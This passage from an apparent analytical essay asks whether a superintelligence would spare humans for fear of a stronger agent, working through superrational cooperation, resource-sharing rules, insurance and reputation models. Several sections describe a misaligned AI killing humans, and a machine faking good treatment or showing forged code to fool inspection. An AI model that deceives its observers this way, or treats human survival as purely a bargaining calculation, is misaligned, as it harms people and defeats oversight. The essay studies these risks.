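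Superrational reasoning usually rules out making an exception for oneself, but the first player has an excuse that no other player can use, because only she has nobody above her. Oesterheld gives an example of an exception that fails. A player called Dennis would like everyone to follow the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have names and selfish motives too, so if Dennis reasons like this, he should expect a player called Dana to exempt Dana.

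A commenter on *It's a 'superrational' extension of the proven optimality of cooperation* made the same objection about the whole universe. An agent that knows it is the strongest anywhere has no reason to follow the rule, and every weaker agent knows this. Any agent that believes it is the strongest will therefore act accordingly. The commenter compared the problem to the unexpected hanging paradox and saw no way out except to deny that the argument is valid.

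In that paradox, a judge tells a prisoner that he will hang on a weekday next week and will not know the day in advance. The prisoner reasons that it cannot be Friday, because by Thursday night he would know. He then rules out Thursday and each earlier day in the same way, and concludes that he is safe. The hangman comes on Wednesday, to his surprise. The players' argument has the same structure, but the prisoner's conclusion is false, while players who refuse because they expect one another to refuse are correct in that expectation.

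Oesterheld suggests that people far down the list might still give if they don't think the problem through. Player 42 refuses only because she has considered what the 41 players above her will do. If she reasoned only that player 41 is in nearly the same position, she would give, and player 41 probably would too. This may work for humans, but a superintelligence would almost certainly notice the rest of the chain. It would need one of three other reasons to give: that nobody can be sure of being first, that the first player would give anyway, or that players would avoid finding out where they stand.

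### Can anyone be sure of being first?

The superrational cooperation post's author replied to the commenter that an agent could be certain of its supremacy only if it had ruled out living in a simulation and solved Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why so old and large a universe shows no sign of other civilisations. The post also argues from typicality. If an observer should reason as though it had been picked at random from all possible observers, then a machine that can grow powerful should expect that others can too, and that it ranks somewhere in the middle.

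A machine in control of Earth knows much more about itself than that it is an observer, and most of the agents in such a lottery may be too far away to matter (see *How likely is a stronger agent that could ever arrive?*). But a machine that its makers switched on last year could hardly be certain that it has no superior, so it would plausibly meet the condition this reply literally states.

That may not be enough, because the chain of refusals can start without much certainty. The game master might tell each player a number that is equally likely to be her true position, one less, or one more. A player who hears 0 must be first, so she keeps her $2. A player who hears 1 is equally likely to be first or second. If she is second, there is a one-in-three chance that the person above her heard 0 and will give nothing. The chance that someone above her might still give is therefore 1/2 × 2/3,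 or one in three. Even if that person were certain to copy her choice, a third of $5 is only $1.67, so she keeps the $2. A player who hears 2 knows that anyone who heard 0 or 1 will give nothing, and her chance is again one in three. The same reasoning applies to each higher number, so every player refuses, although almost none of them knows her exact position.

If the gift is $100 instead of $5, the player who hears 1 gives as long as *r* exceeds 0.06, because a third of $100 multiplied by *r* is then more than $2. The players below her also give, and only those who hear 0 refuse. So a little doubt about rank stops the chain and protects the weak only when mercy means giving up little compared with what it might bring.

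The reply also requires the agent to keep making sacrifices for as long as it is unsure of its rank, and its uncertainty should shrink as it explores. The post suggests programming AIs to strongly expect to meet stronger agents, or even to act as if one were watching. This might work on a machine that never re-examines the belief, but a machine that does would treat it as an estimate to correct, and would lose its reason for mercy if the belief turned out to be false.

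### Would the first player give anyway?

If all the players are updateless, learning their positions doesn't change what they do, because each keeps to the policy that was best before she knew her position. The first player gives even though she knows she will get nothing, so the chain of refusals never begins. Older Brother honours its bargain in the same way.

The loss falls entirely on whoever turns out to rank first. In the game, that player loses $2 once, but the strongest agent in a real universe would lose something every time it came across a weaker one and would never get anything back.

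Everyone else needs many of the other players to be updateless too. Suppose a fraction *u* of the players are updateless and all choose alike, while the rest keep their $2 once they see their place on the list. A player's decision to give can then raise the chance of a gift from above by at most *u*. With a hundred players, more than 40 per cent must be updateless for giving to be worthwhile. If being spared is worth a thousand times what an agent gives up by sparing another, about a tenth of 1 per cent would be enough.

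Timing also matters, because Oesterheld's main case for updatelessness rests on precommitment, which benefits an agent only if it commits before learning the relevant facts. A machine that first considers the matter after concluding that it is the strongest has no such reason to commit. Oesterheld mentions arguments for updatelessness that do not depend on precommitment, but considers them complicated and not well established.

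Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that if an evidential agent rewrote itself into a more committed successor, the successor would try to benefit the agents that its parent was correlated with when the parent made the change. It would keep gathering evidence about who those agents were and adjust its behaviour accordingly, but it would not cooperate because of any new correlations of its own. A machine that rewrote itself on its first day could therefore go on sparing humans long after it had stopped fearing a superior. But if it discovered that its first-day self had never been correlated with stronger agents, it would lose this reason to spare humans.

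Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be updateless. One that can rewrite itself has an incentive to become updateless, but its incentive to spare the weak in particular lasts only until it learns its rank, which may not take long if it thinks quickly.

### Would agents avoid finding out?

On the ladder, the group benefits when players don't know their positions. Suppose one player can secretly look up hers while the other 99 remain ignorant and generous. Looking helps her only if she is first, because she can then keep her $2. She has a 1 in 100 chance of being first, so looking gains her two cents on average. But if players like her also look, the chain of refusals begins and she gets $2 instead of an expected $4.95. She should not look if doing so raises the probability of that collapse by even 0.7 percentage points.

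Information about its rank would be very valuable to a superintelligence. The telescopes that would warn it of an attack would also reveal whether it has a superior, and it could not plan its expansion without some idea of who else is out there. Finnveden argues that evidential agents will seek evidence about whether their correlations are strong enough to make an acausal deal worthwhile, provided that the evidence takes few resources to get and might change their minds. An agent would have trouble finding out whether its superiors reason as it does without also learning whether it has any. Of the three replies, this one would be the hardest for a superintelligence to carry out, since it would have to go without knowledge that it wants for nearly every other purpose.

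Civilisations might instead keep one another ignorant of where they rank. In Oesterheld's thought experiment "Intergalactic relations", many civilisations have evolved along similar lines on different planets, but they started at different times and are now very unequal. Most have decided to conceal themselves to some extent, so none knows which is the most powerful. The reader leads a civilisation that has just met another for the first time. The other civilisation has not managed to harness the energy of its own star and still suffers from diseases that the reader's tiny machines could cure in an instant. The reader's advisers call its defences laughable and recommend destroying it and taking its resources.

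Oesterheld thinks the leader has good reason to refuse if the correlation between civilisations is strong enough. Only correlation with stronger civilisations matters, because the newcomers cannot help the leader either way. The similar evolutionary histories are therefore important, since they give the leader some reason to think that stronger civilisations would hear the same advice and weigh it the same way. A machine whose makers gave it an unusual way of making decisions would have less reason to think so.

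Oesterheld adds that one reason for the civilisations to hide may be to keep everyone ignorant of their rank. If one of them hides, others like it are more likely to do the same, and nobody learns who would win a fight. If they all advertised their strength, the most powerful would realise that it had nothing to fear. It would then have no reason to be kind, unless it was updateless or had committed itself in advance.

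A quiet sky is still not evidence that anyone follows the sparing rule, because a civilisation that only feared attack would hide too, and so would one planning an ambush. A civilisation also has to give up more to stay hidden as it grows, because large-scale use of stars and matter is difficult to conceal. The strongest civilisations, whose ignorance of their own rank matters most, would therefore have to give up the most.

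Concealment cannot stop agents from learning through encounters, either. Suppose a civilisation starts with no idea of its rank and meets others at random. After it has met *k* of them and found them all weaker, the chance that the next one is stronger is 1/(*k* + 2). That is one in three after the first meeting, one in twelve after the tenth and one in 102 after the hundredth. If *r* is 0.1 and the civilisation worries only about its next encounter, then after a hundred such meetings it should still show mercy as long as it would gain more than 1,020 times as much from being spared as it loses by showing mercy. On the ladder's original terms, where that ratio is two and a half, it would have started destroying its neighbours long before.

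### Deals between unequal parties

Later writers call the subject of Oesterheld's paper evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on it from 2017 to 2025, but says it is not among the centre's current research priorities. In the ladder, every player has the same two options. A machine deciding about humans and a superior deciding about the machine have different options and information, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to make the same choice. Some of the work on ECL addresses this problem.

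Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL* (2023), suggests describing the choice more abstractly. Two agents in very different circumstances can both decide to look for a joint policy that would leave everyone who follows it better off, and then do their part. Because this description leaves out each agent's particular situation, one agent's decision may be good evidence that others will decide the same way. Finnveden is less sure whether a simple agent's rough attempt is much evidence of what a more sophisticated agent would do, since the sophisticated agent might revise the procedure considerably. The same doubt applies to a machine guessing how something much cleverer than itself would act.

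Finnveden then works out when two parties with unequal power to help each other can make a deal. Alice can give up *l*A to provide Bob with *g*B, and Bob can give up *l*B to provide Alice with *g*A. Alice believes that taking part makes Bob more likely to take part by *c*AB, and Bob believes the same about Alice by *c*BA. Alice gains if *c*AB × *g*A > *l*A, and Bob gains if *c*BA × *g*B > *l*B. If at least one of them can scale a contribution up or down, some deal will suit them both exactly when

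*c*AB × *c*BA × (*g*A/*l*B) × (*g*B/*l*A) > 1.

For example, suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can give Alice only $1 for each $1 he pays. If each thinks that taking part makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to do so, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 5 = 1.25, which is above 1, so a deal exists. Alice pays $1, Bob pays $2.33, and each expects to gain about 17 cents.

If Bob can give Alice nothing, *g*A is zero, so the whole product is zero however similar they are. By this test, a superintelligence has no deal to make with humans who have nothing to offer. Neighbours on the donation ladder have no deal to make either, since help flows only one way between them. Yet if everybody gives, everybody but the first player gains. The sparing rule therefore has to be a policy that a whole population of agents adopts, each for the help it would get from those above it, rather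 than a collection of bargains between the strong and the weak.

Oesterheld thinks superrational agents can safely exclude from this policy any weaker agents that never cooperate superrationally, because no superrational agent has reason to fear being excluded on the same grounds. Excluding any others is risky for the same reason as a cut-off in the open alliance, a point for which he cites Drescher. Even the safe exclusion might leave out humans, since few of them reason superrationally about anything (see *Does the reasoning scale down to agents as weak as humans?*).

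The condition changes for an agent that cares about what happens far away. Finnveden imagines Alice, who wants only paperclips and can make one for $6 or a staple for $1, and Bob, who wants only staples and pays $6 for either. If each influences the other by 10 percentage points, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, which is below 1, so there is no deal. Suppose instead that the universe contains huge numbers of agents like Alice and like Bob, and that each influences those who share its values by 20 points. What Alice gives up in her own world then hardly matters. Nearly all of the loss to her values comes from the other paperclip-makers who join in when she does, and nearly all of the benefit comes from the staple-makers. Dividing each influence of 0.1 by 0.2 raises the product to 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 × 1 = 1.5, so the deal goes ahead.

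We can change the ladder in the same way. Suppose there are a vast number of ladders, with players who share one another's values scattered among them, and one player wants all such players to do well. If her giving makes the people above those players 10 percentage points more likely to give, and makes the players themselves 20 points more likely to give, the benefit is proportional to 0.99 × $5 × 0.1, or about 50 cents, and the cost to $2 × 0.2, or 40 cents, so she gives. A player with the same 10-point influence who cared only about her own account would compare the 50 cents with the full $2 and refuse. So a machine that wants paperclips to exist anywhere may have a stronger reason to spare weaker agents than one that wants only to stay alive, even though neither cares about humans.

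*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that the benefit would be so large. It sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. If the player's influence were 20 points over those who share her values and only 1 point over the people above them, the benefit would fall to about 5 cents, and she would refuse. DiGiovanni thinks this kind of cooperation may give no practical guidance to humans or early AIs, and probably none to advanced superintelligences either.

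Agents that are willing to cooperate may still leave others out. Finnveden describes three players, *i*, *j* and *k*. Player *i* can press a button that takes $1 each from itself and *k* and gives *j* $3, and *j* has a similar button that takes $1 each from itself and *k* and gives *i* $3. If both press, *i* and *j* each gain $2 and *k* loses $2. Player *k* can pay $1 to give the other two $1 each, and anyone can transfer money. Together the three can make at most $3, so *i* and *j* cannot both gain $2 if *k* is to end up no worse off than it started. They do better by cooperating with each other and ignoring *k*, and each can expect the other to see this. Two superintelligences that would both profit from using up what humans need could reason in the same way.

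## How much would each agent set aside, and which agents would accept the price?

An agent that has decided to spare the weak still has to decide how much to leave them. On the donation ladder, the game master fixes the gift at $5, but a superintelligence dividing a galaxy could leave weaker agents half of it or a single planet. It has to decide what to divide (territory, energy or influence over what gets built) and which weaker agents get a share. If its rule is to be scale-invariant, it also has to avoid fixed amounts. Leaving ten stars would ruin an agent with twelve and be trivial for one with a trillion, so the two would not be following the same rule in any useful sense.

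Timing also matters. One per cent of everything a superintelligence will ever hold would support humans many times over, but humans need sunlight in the first year, when the superintelligence may control one star or only part of one.

### Four candidate rules

The simplest rule is that each agent leaves the same fraction *s* of whatever it holds to the next agent down. This fraction is called the reserved share.

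A second rule protects home territory, as when the stronger machine in Alexander's story leaves the weaker one its own star system. How much the stronger agent gives up depends on how many stars are inhabited. If one star in a million has inhabitants, sparing them all means giving up about a millionth of the stars. A commenter on *It’s a ‘superrational’ extension of the proven optimality of cooperation* likewise thought that the strong would lose little by cooperating if intelligent life is rare. But a machine that humans built would be growing inside its makers' home. It would have to leave with almost nothing if that home is the whole Solar System, but could take nearly everything else if the home is only the Earth and the sunlight that falls on it.

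Under a third rule, agents merge their values, as in the story's values handshake, but give the stronger agent's values more weight. *The Hour I First Believed* imagines one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. Both agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they replace themselves with a single successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander prefers this to dividing territory because the successor can put each resource to its best use and present a united front to any third party.

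But a 60–40 weighting does not always produce a 60–40 mix. If the successor maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks, and a tonne of steel makes equal numbers of either, it will make no thumbtacks, because every tonne scores higher as paperclips. If each original AI had instead valued the square root of its output, thumbtacks would get about 31 per cent of the steel, and if each had valued the logarithm, exactly 40 per cent. With square roots, a party with a weight of one in a million would get about one trillionth of the steel.

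Alexander suggests that the parties might give weaker members extra weight, by the same reasoning that leads an updateless agent to pay after losing a coin toss. He imagines a poor person telling a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich, and that beforehand each would have wanted the other to promise charity. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, a forum post about norms among civilisations that cannot communicate, goes further, arguing that cooperation across a very large universe implies one best compromise among everyone's values. On this view, an agent's own values should guide it only slightly. An agent that accepted this would give up control over nearly everything it does, far more than a reserved share.

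The fourth rule gives each agent a share in proportion to its power. Strong agents would find this rule the easiest to accept, but humans would get almost nothing. Eponymous, a reader of *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, thought that bargaining would push superintelligences toward it. A superintelligence born early in the universe's history has good reason to think it is older than most others it will meet, so it would hold out for better terms. Eponymous expected the older party to end up with the whole gain from the bargain as superintelligences became better at estimating their odds and less averse to risk.

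### What a fixed fraction leaves at each rank

Suppose the top agent starts with everything. It passes down *s* and keeps 1 − *s*. The second agent receives *s*, passes down *s*² and keeps *s*(1 − *s*). In general, the agent *k* ranks below the top ends up with

*s*^*k* × (1 − *s*).

If *s* is 1 per cent, the first three agents hold 99 per cent, 0.99 per cent and 0.0099 per cent. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that is 99 billion stars, 990 million and 9.9 million. The seventh agent gets about a tenth of a star. Humans would therefore do well under a 1 per cent rule if the machine on Earth had few superiors, but badly if it had many.

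The top agent does best if *s* is zero. The second does best if *s* is a half, which leaves it with 25 per cent, and the third if *s* is two-thirds, which leaves it with about 15 per cent.

Suppose an agent does not know its rank and is equally likely to hold any of *n* ranks. If the lowest agent keeps everything it receives, the holdings add up to the same total for any value of *s*, so the agent expects 1/*n* of that total. An agent that cares only about its expected holding therefore has no reason to prefer a generous rule to a stingy one. The donation ladder is different because the giver loses $2 and the recipient gains $5. When agents only pass resources down, any benefit must come from another source, such as a dislike of risk.

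### A gamble on everything

Suppose two agents do not yet know which of them is stronger. Let *q* be one agent's chance of being the stronger, so that its chance of having a superior, *p* in the earlier sections, is 1 − *q*. The stronger agent takes everything if there is no agreement, and leaves *s* to the weaker if there is one. For now, assume that the two agents' choices are certain to match, so *r* is 1.

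An agent with linear utility values each extra star as much as the last. It expects *q* without the agreement and *q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*s* with it. Its gain is therefore

*s*(1 − 2*q*),

which is positive only if *q* is below a half. Making the share smaller does not change its mind. If it has a 60 per cent chance of being the stronger, a 1 per cent share loses it 0.2 per cent of the universe on average. A share a thousand times smaller loses it a thousand times less, but it still loses.

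In response to *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, the commenter aphyer objected that a machine valuing paperclips linearly would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of a universe full of them to the certainty of half a universe.

Suppose instead that an agent values the square root of what it holds. One per cent of the universe is then worth a tenth as much to it as the whole. Its expected value is *q* without the agreement and 0.995*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) with a 1 per cent share, so it does better with the agreement as long as *q* is below about 0.95. It will accept even when it is 19 times as likely to give up the 1 per cent as to receive it.

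The table gives holdings when there are many ranks, and the highest *q* at which a square-root agent accepts the two-agent deal. A linear agent's limit is 0.5 in every row.

| Share passed down | Top agent keeps | Second keeps | Third keeps | Square-root agent accepts up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.86 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.99% | 0.0099% | 0.95 |
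| 0.01% | 99.99% | about 0.01% | about 0.000001% | 0.995 |
| One millionth | nearly all | about a millionth | about a trillionth | 0.9995 |

A square-root agent also has a preferred share, which satisfies *s*/(1 − *s*) = ((1 − *q*)/*q*)². At even odds it prefers an equal split. It prefers to give up about 1.2 per cent if it is 90 per cent sure of being the stronger, and about 0.01 per cent if it is 99 per cent sure. Such an agent would therefore give up a great deal if it were deeply uncertain about its rank, and very little only if it were almost sure that nobody stronger existed. Defenders of the sparing rule usually say both that the machine is deeply uncertain and that it need give up very little, a combination this agent would not choose.

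An agent doesn't have to be mostly risk-averse to agree to set aside a small share. Suppose 99 per cent of its utility is linear in resources, the remaining 1 per cent follows the square root, and it is 90 per cent sure of being the stronger. It would refuse to set aside 1 per cent but would accept any share below about 1.6 millionths. The square root rises so steeply near zero that, for shares this small, the expected gain in that part of its utility outweighs the expected loss in the linear part.

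Even a purely linear agent can accept the deal if the stakes are uneven. If an older superintelligence would hold a hundred times as much as the machine could win, a given fraction of the elder's holdings is a hundred times larger than the same fraction of the machine's. The machine then accepts unless it is more than about 99 per cent sure of being the stronger. A linear agent may also accept a merger because it makes better use of resources. In the story's example of towers and mirrors, a merger gives each machine 80 per cent of its maximum for certain, so a linear one should agree unless its chance of winning is above 80 per cent.

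### Insurance against being the weaker

The two-agent deal is a form of mutual insurance, in which people who face separate risks agree to cover one another's losses. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, analyses a case in which the United States and China do not know which of them will use advanced AI to dominate the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country values the logarithm of what it controls, so each tenfold increase is worth the same to it.

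At even odds, the gamble is worth only as much to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an equal split would give each 5,000. Both would accept the equal split unless one had more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning. Forethought measures the gain from a deal as the 10,000 units minus the smallest guaranteed amounts the two would accept. The gain is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and 879 when it has a 99 per cent chance.

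Waiting wastes much of the possible gain from a deal, because new information will probably move the odds away from even. Forethought shows that the expected gain never rises with delay. A new superintelligence that knows little about the universe is in the best position to insure itself, just as a homeowner has to buy insurance before lightning strikes the house. This fits the behavior of 9-tsiak, which bargains almost as soon as it wakes.

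But the United States and China can talk to each other. Forethought notes that the side that is ahead may want to hold out for better terms, and that the side that is behind can offer it a larger share in return for its agreement. A superintelligence cannot make that offer to a stronger agent it has never met.

The sparing rule also differs from ordinary insurance in who receives the premium. Members of a mutual fund pay into the pot from which they may later draw, but the machine would set aside resources for humans and hope for protection from a stronger agent. It must therefore multiply the value of that protection by *r*. Critch (2026), in *Schelling goodness and shared morality as a goal*, speculates that sentient beings in general would want a "cosmic insurance contract" in case they one day became powerless. That would explain why they might all like such a rule, but a machine that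 already has power over humans needs a reason to keep following it.

Linear agents can profit by selling insurance. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie values resources linearly and Bob values their logarithm. Each will receive either 100 units or 10, with equal probability. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units in the good case, and she agrees to pay him 8 in the bad one. Her average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob's average falls, but he now values his position as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6.

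A machine with linear utility could make a similar deal with a more cautious superior. If the machine is 90 per cent sure that it is the stronger party, it gains by leaving 1 per cent to the weaker one, provided that it would receive 10 per cent if it turned out to be the weaker. An agent with square-root utility would gladly accept the other side of that deal. But the two would be following different rules, so the machine leaving 1 per cent is poor evidence that an unseen superior leaves 10 per cent.

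### A little sunlight

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) disputes the argument that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of the energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks. Yudkowsky's point is that aVery small loss is still one a superintelligence may have no reason to accept.

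Yudkowsky says Arnault could easily afford the $77 but would have to want to spend it on that particular thing. If he gave $77 to causes at random, he would run out of money before making three billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that.

Critics reply that this argument does not rule out a very small gift, and they think a misaligned AI might well spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want. It might do so because it cares about them slightly or because someone elsewhere would give it something in return. The critics add that it might still kill a great many people in a conflict or in a race to expand. Competition might eliminate any slight kindness, though an AI that spent only a trillionth of its resources on humans would hardly be at a disadvantage.

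Whether such a gift would be enough depends on what the AI counts as its resources. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. A trillionth is only about 1/450 of it. That would still supply hundreds of times the 800 gigawatts that Yudkowsky estimates all human bodies need, but it would not keep the oceans liquid or the forests alive. A trillionth of a galaxy of 100 billion stars would be a tenth of a star, or more than 200 million times Earth's sunlight, but the AI would have to spend it early enough to keep people alive.

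Fear of a superior gives the machine a reason to want to leave the gap without caring about anyone on Earth. Imagine that Arnault suspects that a much richer man may one day control his entire fortune, and will treat him as he has treated people poorer than himself. The $77 is then a premium. The suspicion also shortens the list of causes he has to consider, because it gives him a reason to help people poorer than himself and no reason to fund anything else. (That list may still be long; see *Does the reasoning scale down to agents as weak as humans?*)

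What a machine would give up depends on its utility function and the rule it follows. A square-root agent that follows a fixed-fraction rule, and whose choice is certain to match its superior's, would give up Earth's sunlight if it thought the chance of having a superior was above about 1 in 94,000. If sparing humans raised the probability of the superior's mercy by only one percentage point, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 940. A linear agent under the same rule would refuse unless it thought a superior was more likely than not, however little sunlight Earth needed. Giving up a tiny share would get it only an equally tiny share in return, so Yudkowsky is right that, for this agent, the small size of the sacrifice is no reason to make it.

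Protecting home territory changes the linear agent's answer. A machine that holds the Sun would give up one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output and could keep the rest if a superior arrived. It would accept if the chance of a superior multiplied by *r* exceeded 1 in 2.2 billion. But this works only if its makers' home counts as one planet and its own home as a whole star. If it had to leave them the whole Solar System, it would refuse, because it would be giving up as much as it could hope to keep. When the chance of a superior is this small, the machine would also have to consider equally unlikely superiors with the opposite policy, such as one that destroys machines for sparing possible rivals.

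Yudkowsky also argues that a superintelligence would probably have at least one goal that a little more energy could always serve, which is enough to make it want to enclose the whole Sun. But an agent can always want more energy without having linear utility. A square-root agent does, yet it would give some energy up as insurance. So a superintelligence that would take everything by default might still insure itself if the loss were small.

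### Choosing a share without talking

An agent cannot ask stronger agents what share they leave to weaker ones. If each agent chooses the share it prefers, the shares will differ, because agents have different goals and different odds of being the stronger. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of being the stronger might prefer to leave less than a hundredth of what it would leave if it were only 90 per cent sure. The weakest agents would then depend on the agents with the least reason to be generous.

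A focal point would help. This is an option that agents who cannot communicate each expect the others to pick because it stands out. Critch gives the example of people who must meet in Paris but haven't arranged where. Each thinks of the Eiffel Tower, expects the others to think of it too, and so becomes surer of going there. Famous landmarks, round numbers and simple arguments can all be focal points. Once one option seems slightly more likely to be chosen than the rest, everyone's effort to match the others makes it much more likely.

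Which option stands out depends on who is choosing. One of Critch's readers, a Parisian, first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame. He then put the question to an AI model, which suggested the Eiffel Tower when he asked in English and the square when he asked in French. Similarly, one per cent stands out as a round number to people who count in tens, but a species that counts in eights might find one sixty-fourth more natural.

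Zero and one half are shares that would stand out in any system of counting, and no share between them is an obvious choice. Setting aside nothing is the policy that the sparing rule is supposed to replace. Setting aside half is more than most strong agents would accept, since even a square-root agent refuses to do so once it is more than 71 per cent sure that it is the stronger.

The numbers need not match exactly. People trying to meet in Paris fail if they choose different landmarks, but a machine that leaves 2 per cent still benefits from a superior that leaves 1. The danger is that the amounts keep shrinking. Without a conspicuous number to stop at, a machine tempted to leave half as much has to suppose that its superior felt the same temptation.

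A yes-or-no rule needs no number. Critch asks how civilisations of every kind would answer "Is stealing good or bad?" if they were all trying to give the same answer. He thinks they would converge on "bad" because the argument for it is short and general. On that argument, a system whose parts constantly rob one another has to spend its resources on guarding against theft. He thinks this applies between groups as well as within them. A comment on *Acausal normalcy* adds that norms about actual boundaries stand out because the boundary does not depend on anyone's opinion. Both points favour a rule that protects each agent's home territory over one that sets aside a fixed fraction.

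Wei Dai, another reader, doubted that every civilisation would see stealing as an important question. He routinely shuts down AI coding agents and takes back the resources he gave them. A civilisation of such agents, all serving one central superintelligence, might think taking without permission was efficient, or never think about it. Critch also distinguishes recognising a norm from following it. He recalls communities where everyone knew the expected answer was "premarital sex is bad" and most people had it anyway. *Acausal normalcy* suggests that common practice could itself become a focal point, but a machine that has met no other agents does not know what the common practice is.

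The boundary of an agent's home territory is also unclear. Humans live on one planet, depend on a star and might have reached many other stars, so a machine could draw the boundary around any of these. It would want its superior to draw generous boundaries around the weak, but the superior, like the machine, is tempted to draw them tightly. If their choices match, a machine that leaves humans only the Earth should expect to keep only the smallest territory that a superior could plausibly call its home.

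## What would hold an agent to the arrangement?

A machine could also ignore the rule. Suppose it has taken everything on Earth and the humans are dead. The superior it feared has not arrived and may never do so. If the acausal argument is right, the machine now has evidence that its superiors may not spare it, but it has lost nothing yet, and a causal decision theorist would not have counted that evidence as a reason to hold back. Defenders of the sparing rule have therefore looked for something that would impose a loss on a machine that breaks it.

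### Sparing only those who spared others

A superior could check how a weaker machine had treated those below it, then spare the machine if it had spared them and take everything from it if it had not. The machine would then have an ordinary causal reason for mercy. In the inequality *p* × *r* × *b* > *c*, *r* becomes the amount by which a clean record raises the machine's chance of being spared. If the superior misjudges records with probability *e* in either direction, *r* is 1 − 2*e*, which is 0.8 when it misjudges one record in ten and zero when it misjudges half of them.

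In human groups, punishing someone takes effort and risks a fight, so everyone would rather leave it to somebody else. Someone then has to punish those who fail to punish, and so on without end. A much stronger superior, however, gains by destroying a weaker machine and taking its stars, so it needs no encouragement to punish a machine with a bad record. It does need encouragement to spare one with a good record, and that can come only from its own superior. The higher agent would have to treat destroying a well-behaved machine as an offence, but not destroying a killer. This chain of supervision ends at an agent that answers to nobody, which is where the backward induction described earlier begins.

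Researchers study a similar problem as indirect reciprocity, in which Alice decides how to treat Bob by looking at how Bob treated Charlie. In direct reciprocity, she looks only at how Bob treated her. Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025) analyse both in one model in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas*. In each round, two randomly chosen members of a population interact, and each cooperates or defects. Everyone else watches but may misread what they did. They prove that full cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone. This holds for every two-player social dilemma and either kind of reciprocity, provided that players are likely enough to meet again and errors are rare enough.

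The thresholds are simplest in a game where a player pays *c* to give someone else *b*. With direct reciprocity, the chance that the same two players meet again must be at least *c*/*b*. With indirect reciprocity among *n* players, it must be at least

*c* / (*b* + (*n* − 2)((1 − 2*e*)*b* − *c*)).

If the giver of a gift loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, direct reciprocity requires a one-in-three chance of meeting again. For ten players who learn about one another without error, indirect reciprocity requires only about 5 per cent, or about 7 per cent with a 10 per cent error rate. Indirect reciprocity's advantage disappears when observers are wrong a third of the time. But if the recipient gains a thousand times what the giver loses, as might be true of mercy, indirect reciprocity still has the lower threshold even when observers are wrong 49.9 per cent of the time.

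That is encouraging for the sparing rule, but the equilibrium gives a machine very little reason to comply. The proof uses "equalizer" strategies, which fix what the other player earns whatever she does. Hübner and colleagues simulated 100 random strategies in populations of equalizers, and all earned the same. A machine whose superiors played this way would neither gain nor lose by killing humans. The equilibrium is also not evolutionarily stable, because other strategies can spread by chance. For example, if everyone is merciful, an agent that never checks records does as well as one that does, so agents that don't check can become common enough that killers go unpunished.

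Superiors would also need fairly detailed records. An observer who sees only that Bob defected cannot tell whether he attacked unprovoked or was responding to an attack. Hübner and colleagues found that, with more than two players and some errors, strategies that use only this information generally cannot support cooperation based on what players did to third parties. Observers must also know what the other side did in the same encounter. A superior that found a dead species would have to know whether the species had attacked first, and the machine that killed it would have every reason to claim that it had.

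The model's players are also equals who meet repeatedly, so each has reason to fear the others. A stronger agent that ignores records loses nothing unless an even stronger one keeps records too.

### What could a superior find out?

A superior could inspect the machine's mind or look at what happened to its makers. Inspecting the mind would show what the machine is disposed to do, which matters to a superior looking for an ally.

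Readers of *The Demiurge's Older Brother* disagreed about whether inspection would work. Eponymous thought that an AI that could rewrite its own code and show the result to others could make promises that no human can make. But a more advanced AI might show a less advanced one a fake, so he expected an arms race between lying and detecting lies. MartMart answered that even the possibility of the liars winning would undo the bargain. Naclador objected that there would be no code to show, because developers train AIs instead of programming them. Another reader replied that a neural network is still code in a broad sense. That is true, but a more advanced AI that could read every number in a network might still struggle to predict what the network would do.

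The superior should be able to inspect the machine because it is the more capable of the two. For the arrangement to work, the machine has to believe that superiors reward good records, but the same gap in ability prevents it from inspecting a superior to find out. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs might instead oversee the construction of a third that both trust. This could bind them in future, but it would not reveal what either had done before they met.

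If a superintelligence's makers are still alive, that is evidence of how it has treated them. Keeping them alive may take too few resources to prove much about its character, but a stronger agent that rewards good treatment of the weak may not care about the motive.

A greater danger is that the machine fakes the good treatment. It could kill nearly everyone and keep a few well-fed survivors on display, or alter their brains so they seemed content under any questioning. It could also store enough information to rebuild some humans and do so only when a visitor appeared. If a convincing fake requires less than *c*, a selfish machine will fake. Superiors that expect this will give no credit for humans who seem content, so even a machine willing to treat humans well would gain nothing from it.

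A machine would find it harder to fool a much stronger observer with faked evidence than to fool a near-equal. If its makers were thriving, it could invite inspection and keep detailed archives. The machine cannot recall light that has already left Earth. A superior a thousand light years away with large enough telescopes would first see the planet as it was before the machine took over, and could then watch the change. The observer might see that the cities had gone dark, but if they stayed lit, it would have much more trouble telling whether the people in them were free.

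### Agreement by proof

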